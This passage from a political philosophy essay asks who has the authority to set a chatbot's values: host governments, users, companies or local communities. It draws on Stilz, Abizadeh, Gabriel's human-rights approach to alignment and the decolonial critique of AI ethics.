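Now suppose the town is in a monarchy whose government wants the chatbot to support the ruler's political positions, as one anonymous source reported about the United Arab Emirates. The government controls the territory and its officials negotiated the deal, but nobody asked the residents. If territory matters because the people who live there share interests, the government can claim a say on that basis only to the extent that it represents them.

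Stilz thinks that even without elections, people can govern themselves through a monarch if they share a commitment to that system and the monarch acts on it. But her conditions are demanding. People must be free to form and express their own judgements, the state must protect their basic rights, and they must have some way to withdraw their support.

A chatbot that hides criticism of the king makes the first condition harder to meet. The government could not then cite public approval as its authority for the political line, because the line might have helped produce that approval. An elected government could have the same problem if it ordered a chatbot to conceal a scandal shortly before an election. It would help if the chatbot told users what it had left out, as OpenAI promises for its consumer products, because residents would at least know there was something to dispute.

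Foreign residents live under the government's laws and use the same chatbot, so on Abizadeh's principle it owes them a justification too, even if they can never become citizens. The government has no authority to set a political line for the 40 million users abroad, because they don't live under its institutions and have not endorsed them in any way. Hosting the machines doesn't give it that authority.

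A company can refuse a government's request to write propaganda without claiming a right to govern the country, just as a translator can refuse to work on a forged confession without claiming to be a judge. The company's position is weaker if it then replaces the government's politics with its own, because it too needs to explain why users should have to accept its politics.

### Limits that different cultures could accept

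None of these principles would protect people adequately on its own. Users in one country might vote for a chatbot that reports religious converts to the police, and a town council might approve it. Human rights are supposed to rule this out, whoever holds authority. Critics reply that human rights are mainly Western values, and that an American developer that enforces them abroad is imposing its own outlook.

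In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubted that any known moral theory contains the whole truth. Even if one did, reasonable people would still disagree about it, so building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who were not persuaded. He therefore looked for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their different moral beliefs.

Gabriel took seriously the idea that an AI system should follow the principles of justice of the society it works in, provided they have the right kind of public support. But he gave three reasons for wanting wider principles too. Some societies support oppressive practices. Even decent societies come into conflict when their moral views differ. And AI may be as hard to divide along national lines as the internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it.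 He also rejected the strongest form of the host government's claim, that "whoever happens to govern a territory" may decide how AI is used there.

Gabriel saw human rights as one promising basis for wider agreement. One person may support a right to life because they believe life is sacred, and another because they believe the protection makes everyone better off. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement, where people support the same principle for different reasons, an overlapping consensus. Gabriel cited scholars who have found support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought.

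He also proposed using a thought experiment from Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. In our example, you might be a farmer by the river, a user in Lagos, the king or an engineer at the company. You would probably want to protect the farmer's water, since you might need it. You would also be reluctant to let the king control what the user reads, because there is only one king and 40 million users. Gabriel thought people in this position would choose safe systems. He suggested more tentatively that they would also choose some human control and a fair share of the benefits for the worst off.

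Gabriel acknowledged problems with using human rights to guide AI. Protections against violence have wide support but leave most of a chatbot's behaviour undecided, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone must work out how they apply to a machine. Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI guidelines and found agreement on words such as "fairness" but substantial disagreement about what they meant. People in Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing the guidelines. Gabriel concluded that it might be too early to speak of a consensus on AI.

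Later work has defended a modest version of his proposal. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) calls human rights a "morality of the depths", necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) argues that the consensus already exists, since China and countries in Africa and South America recognise some basic protections under various names. This helps answer the charge that such protections are purely Western, though a government can include a right in its constitution and still imprison people who exercise it.

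*Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the separate worry that values with majority support can still place heavy burdens on minorities, and that alignment can produce a false consensus by hiding disagreement. Gabriel's approach also faces this problem if officials and senior clergy speak for their culture. An overlapping consensus among the world's governments might leave out atheists in one country and a religious minority in another.

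### The decolonial critique

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They borrow from historians the distinction between a metropole, where power is concentrated, and its periphery. Technology companies can be metropoles, with their users on the periphery. When such a company presents its ethics as universal, it often generalises the ethics of whoever is already dominant.

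Mohamed and colleagues describe how the British company Cambridge Analytica tested its political tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they didn't see their interests reflected in it. Mohamed and colleagues want dialogue between cultures, more local design, and systems driven by the communities they are meant to serve.

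This critique supports two different claims in the imaginary town. If the town is poor and its river serves richer people elsewhere, the arrangement resembles the colonial extraction of raw materials, which strengthens the case for compensation and control over the site. But the communities the chatbot is meant to serve are its users. If the town were in Norway and most users in Nigeria, letting the town write the chatbot's values would repeat the pattern that Mohamed and colleagues object to.

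The critique is more a warning to Gabriel than a refutation. He cited the paper when he discussed the danger of domination. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked with him at DeepMind, cited an article of his and thanked him for his help. They also warned against reducing the world to "the West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. A minister who rejects human rights as foreign may be doing that if the dissidents in his prisons are asking for those rights.

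Mohamed and colleagues' objection to Cambridge Analytica also depends on a standard that holds in more than one country. They think the company's conduct in Kenya was wrong because Kenyans were owed the same protection as Britons. If local rules alone decided right and wrong, Kenya's weak data protection would have made that conduct acceptable. They reject universal principles written by a small group of powerful people alone, which leaves room for principles that others have helped to write.

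This suggests testing a proposed limit by asking whether people with different moral traditions, including people with little power, can find their own reasons to accept it. Asking where the idea was first written down isn't enough, since a good idea can come from anywhere. A ban on helping the police find religious converts would probably pass this test, but a requirement that every chatbot discuss marriage the way a Californian therapist would probably would not.

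### Local choice without relativism

People disagree about morality, and surveys can measure that disagreement. Moral relativism, in its simplest form, holds that an action is right in a society if that society approves of it. This does not follow from the disagreement, since people can also disagree about questions that have a right answer, as they once did about whether the Earth moves.

Relativism is a poor defence of other cultures, although many people are drawn to it because it seems respectful of them. If a powerful society approves of imposing its values on others, a relativist must accept that it is right to do so, because its own standards are the only ones that apply to it. The principle that no society should impose its values on another is universal, so relativism cannot support it. Relativism also leaves open whose approval counts when a society's king, clergy and students disagree,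 and it gives no reason to listen to the students.

Stilz offers a better argument for letting a society choose, which is that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect commitments they share. She gives the example of the Navajo Nation deciding whether its primary schools should teach in Navajo or only in English. The choice affects outsiders, including textbook companies and English teachers, but she thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone. They could choose badly and still be entitled to choose. By the same reasoning, Kazakh speakers would be entitled to decide how formally a Kazakh chatbot addresses the elderly, or how much weight it gives to parents' wishes when someone asks about marriage.

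Abizadeh discusses several other reasons for separate political units, all based on autonomy. Different societies give people a range of ways to live, and dividing power makes a worldwide tyranny less likely. People also have more influence in a small group than in a large one. These reasons apply fairly well to chatbots. If one company's staff set the values of every model, any moral mistake they made would reach everyone, and Gabriel points out that past societies accepted serious injustices without noticing. Having several models with different values would make such a mistake easier to notice and escape.

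Abizadeh's reasons also limit what a society may do with its choice. He argued that a variety of societies is valuable to people only if they can move between them, and that other countries protect people from a local tyrant only if those people can enter. Similarly, a public that votes for a more traditional chatbot adds to the variety its members can choose from. If their government blocks all the others, they lose that variety, and a young woman who wants different advice about her marriage has no other chatbot to ask.
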